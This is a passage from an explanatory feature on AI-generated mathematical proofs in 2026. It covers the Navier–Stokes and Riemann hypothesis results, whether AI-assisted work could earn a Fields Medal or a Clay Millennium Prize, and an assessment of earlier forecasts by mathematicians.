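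OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes was harder to learn from. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues describe it as "mostly incomprehensible", though they have little doubt that it is correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who works on these equations, also found the paper obscure and regretted that it left out the model's chain of thought and its exchanges with people. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have since written a simpler version, but it took them until late November. Collas argues that this kind of work takes the most effort. Machines can easily establish that a proof is correct, but researchers still have to read it, repair it, teach it and find its place in the subject, which can take years.

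Lean code can be part of that work. De Moura notes that Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified a difficult proof of Scholze's without fully understanding it. Scholze had lingering doubts about his proof, and said Lean had helped people find their way through the proof's "thick jungle". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues criticise some AI results, including the Navier–Stokes release and the October papers, but praise OpenAI's unit distance result and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because mathematicians could learn from these two results and build on them.

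Bin Dong, of Peking University, is more optimistic than Tao about solving problems quickly. He told Hu and Yu that people have explored only a small part of mathematics, so each solution opens up new structures and questions. AI also makes it easier to learn a technique from another subfield, which used to require finding an expert or spending a long time reading the literature. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, similarly contrasts a "checklist model", in which progress means solving problems that people have already listed, with one in which mathematics is always unfinished. Every AI proof leaves people with less to do on the checklist model, but can give them more to do if mathematics is always unfinished. Kasirzadeh works at DeepMind as well as at Carnegie Mellon.

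Tao and Dong also disagree about what to do. In September, Tao suggested it might be necessary to keep AI away from certain types of problems. Dong would restrict it in teaching, where students need to do their own thinking, but not in research. He would judge a paper by whether it advances mathematics and require its authors to say exactly where they used AI.

The organisers of the Mathathon, a student competition at Caltech, reached a compromise with its critics. According to Kakaes, they had planned for 100 teams to use AI on open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching sum from OpenAI. Thousands of people quickly signed an open letter against the event. Its writers feared that companies would take credit for the students' work and that the event would produce a flood of poor papers. Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the two sides together,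 and both companies dropped out. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, then suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. The organisers began collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one of more than 250 pages that filled an issue of a journal in 1963. Under the new rules, participants would have 40 hours to work on these proofs, and some teams would spend another two months revising and writing up their work with mentors.

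## The hope of a joint Fields Medal by 2030, and the article's other forecasts

Thang Luong hoped that AI and mathematicians would jointly win a Fields Medal, perhaps by 2030. Whether they can depends on the quality of the work and on the prize's rules. The 25 mathematicians who criticised AI companies in September have all won the medal.

### Who can win and who decides

The International Mathematical Union presents the Fields Medals every four years at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to its *Fields Medal* page, they recognise existing work and the promise of future achievement. Candidates must not turn 40 before 1 January of the Congress year, so the 2030 medals are for people born in 1990 or later.

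The Union's Executive Committee appoints a selection committee, which the Union's president normally chairs. The selection committee must choose at least two winners, with "a strong preference for four", and take account of the diversity of mathematical fields. A 1924 resolution provided for two medals, and the limit has been four since 1966. Only the chair's name is public until the award. The Union has since named the ten people who made the final decision for 2026 and three others, including Larry Guth, who had withdrawn because of conflicts of interest. Such conflicts may be more common by 2030, since mathematicians are taking jobs at AI companies.

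The four Fields Medals awarded in July 2026 went to Yu Deng, John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman and Hong Wang. A joint medal by Luong's date could therefore only be awarded at the 2030 Congress. According to the mathematics magazine Plus (2026), Glasgow and Dublin will host it, and the Union's next president is Ulrike Tillmann, who would normally chair the medal committee.

The practical deadline is earlier than the Congress. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Tsimerman received an email from the Union's president on a Friday in January 2026 and learned the following Monday that he had won, six months before the ceremony. If the next committee keeps to the same timetable, it will decide by about January 2030. The 2026 committee made its choice before GPT-5.4 Pro proved #1196 in April, so July's awards are no evidence of how a committee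 would treat such work.

### What "jointly" could mean

Taken literally, a joint win would be a medal shared by a person and an AI system, which the Union's published conditions do not provide for. The age limit of 40 would not exclude a language model, but the conditions were clearly written for human candidates. The International Mathematical Union's *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award*, which cover another of its prizes, refer explicitly to "living, natural persons". The Fields Medal page has no such phrase, but giving a medal to Claude or Gemini would still require a rule change or a very strained reading of the current rules.

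Human collaborators don't share a medal either. Tsimerman is known partly for proving the André–Oort conjecture, which says that certain special points can gather in a geometric space only for a geometric reason. He completed the proof in 2021 with Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar, using a strategy that began with Pila, but only Tsimerman received a medal in July.

The more realistic possibility is therefore that a person wins for results obtained with AI. The published conditions don't mention tools, so they already permit this. If a candidate born in 1990 or later had a record like that of Levent Alpöge, who worked with Claude on the Jacobian counterexample, the six-dimensional sphere and the Riemann hypothesis, the committee would have to decide how much of it was the candidate's own achievement. It would also have to judge the candidate's promise, which is even harder if anyone might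 be able to get the same work from the next model.

The committee could also award the medal to the mathematician alone and name the AI system in the citation, the short official statement of what the winner did. The published conditions neither require nor forbid this. It would be a small concession by the Union and might satisfy Luong, though the winner would still be the mathematician.

The International Mathematical Union could change its rules, since it has revised its awards before. Its *Statutes IMU Abacus Medal* record that the Executive Committee established that medal in 2019 to continue an older prize, with the first award planned for 2022. The Union's *IMU News 138* (2026) describes another new medal, for a career stage that the existing awards had not covered. A new prize for work with AI, separate from the Fields Medal, could be ready by 2030 on a similar schedule.

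The International Mathematical Union's main public step on AI has been to endorse the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Christoph Sorger, the Union's secretary general, told member organisations in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) that its Executive Committee and Committee on Publishing had followed the drafting closely. He presented the declaration as a response to AI's effect on day-to-day research, which is a separate question from who should receive medals. In an editorial in *IMU News 137* (2026), he called many of the developments exciting but wrote that mathematicians must examine the questions these raise.

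### Would the work be good enough?

Tsimerman's career suggests that the kind of originality seen in AI proofs can be worth a medal. He told Quanta Magazine that the "golden goose" is to bring expertise from one area to another "where it's useful but not yet used". The unit distance counterexample applied number theory to plane geometry in this way. But Tsimerman has also helped build new theory. With Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe, he developed a framework for showing that certain spaces have a hidden algebraic structure. His former adviser, Peter Sarnak, calls him both a problem solver and a theory builder. Most of the well-known AI results of 2026, by contrast, solve existing problems.

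The committee's standards may also change. In Axios' *AI is changing math*, Terence Tao predicts a move from "an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". If he is right, solving a famous problem will distinguish a candidate less in 2030 than it did in 2026, and a good theory or a well-chosen question may count for more.

In a forecast published in July, Tsimerman predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that they would be preparing for careers that may not exist. On his timetable, AI would surpass mathematicians about 18 months before the next committee decides. It would then be doubtful that people would share the medal with AI, as Luong hopes, because they might have contributed little to the best work.

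### The Clay Institute and the million dollars

The Clay Mathematics Institute already has to decide whether Alpöge should receive $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). Of the award, he said, "We haven't decided."

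The current rules for the Millennium Prizes date from September 2018. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute can only then appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it.

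Alpöge and Claude's proof began as 17 million lines of Lean, equivalent to 250,000 pages according to The Week. No journal could referee that in the usual way. The institute may relax its conditions on publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and experts can easily give that advice about a computer-checked proof. General acceptance is harder to get. The institute can judge it by the number and quality of independent articles and conferences that discuss the solution, so people must first understand the proof well enough to write and talk about it.

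The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, takes the same position. The institute acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but it considers their principles still valid. These concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and on this view a Lean check establishes only correctness. The institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects the route to human understanding to be "arduous".

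If a journal published the proof in January 2027, the institute could not consider it before January 2029. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) recounts that the only Millennium prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came in 2010, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman put his proof online. A similar delay would put a prize for the Riemann hypothesis in about 2034.

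The Fields Medal page mentions no waiting period, so the Union could be the first to reward the proof. A medal might help Alpöge win the Clay prize, because other awards for a solution count as evidence that mathematicians have accepted it.

Deciding who solved the problem is a separate difficulty. The Clay Mathematics Institute can give the money to one person or divide it among several solvers or their heirs. Its rules have no clause about AI. As with the Fields Medal, nothing in them excludes a person who used a model or suggests that a model could win.

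Under the prize rules, if a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else had published, the institute may mention those insights in the citation or recommend including their author in the award. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it could in principle include Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, though OpenAI's proof differs from their method in its main step. OpenAI does not intend to seek that prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, but nobody can apply for it. The institute watches the literature and decides which solutions to consider.

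If the institute cannot settle the attribution, it may award nothing. It doesn't have to explain its decision, and its deliberations normally stay private for 50 years, so the Union may not learn the reasons for the institute's decision about AI.

### The other forecasts

Several other people in the feature made forecasts, though some were too vague to be wrong.

| Who | Forecast in May 2026 | Position in early December |
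|---|---|---|
| Luong | Google's models might reach ten-page proofs soon | A Google system has written a 22-page draft |
| Luong | A hundred pages are out of reach for now | OpenAI released a 166-page proof in September |
| Sellke | People will choose the problems "for a while" | People still choose nearly all of them |
| Bubeck and others | AI will match the greatest mathematicians in time | No deadline, so nothing to score |
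| Gómez-Serrano | No guess about the next five years | Nothing to score |

Castelvecchi reported that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most. Luong said Google's internal models already did better and might soon reach ten pages. "One hundred is not within their capabilities right now," he said, but he added that Google was working towards it.

Events overtook this forecast faster than any of the others. Alpöge's August paper on the six-dimensional sphere came to nearly 100 pages, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript passed that length less than four months after the feature appeared. However, Luong was talking about what a model can do. The Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents with some human steering, so it doesn't show that one model can write a hundred correct pages in a single run.

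Length was also a poor guide to importance. The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines, yet it disproved a much better-known conjecture than most long AI proofs have settled. Luong thought longer proofs would be a mixed blessing because human referees were already overstretched, and that view has held up well. Lean now does some of the checking, but people still have to work through the longest proofs to understand them.

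Mark Sellke's forecast was about the choice of problems, which he called "more a judgement call". One apparent counterexample came before the November proof, when an unreleased version of Claude greatly improved a decades-old result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland told Axios that this showed AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", not just solving the problems people give it.

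But people had chosen the subject. Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which each worked on part of the task, and generated 31 million tokens (short pieces of text). It improved a bound on a related quantity but did not settle the hypothesis. Sutherland has a point, because an important part of research is finding a related question that can be answered when the original is too hard. But that involves less freedom than choosing what to study.

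The other major results fit Sellke's forecast better. Liam Price chose #1196, OpenAI's staff assigned the Millennium problems, and the model behind the October manuscripts was also given its problems. Sellke didn't define "a while", but people were still choosing the problems seven months later.

Javier Gómez-Serrano declined to make a forecast, telling Castelvecchi that he did not "even dare to think" about the next five years because "at this point anything can happen". He works on the equations of fluid flow, and within four months an AI system had solved the most famous problem in that area.

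### Litt's bet

When Daniel Litt made his bet in March 2025, he gave AI a 25 per cent chance of writing a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. A year later, before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, he already expected to lose.

The change of mind is more informative than losing the bet would be, because it came when most of the bet's term remained. A loss alone wouldn't prove that 25 per cent was a bad estimate, since events with that probability should happen one time in four.

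Litt's bet may already be lost, depending on how one reads "the best". Timothy Gowers thought the unit distance paper good enough for a leading journal, but few of the papers such a journal publishes each year are among the best work of their time. The Navier–Stokes theorem is a stronger candidate, but the bet was about writing a paper, and several mathematicians found OpenAI's manuscript mostly incomprehensible.
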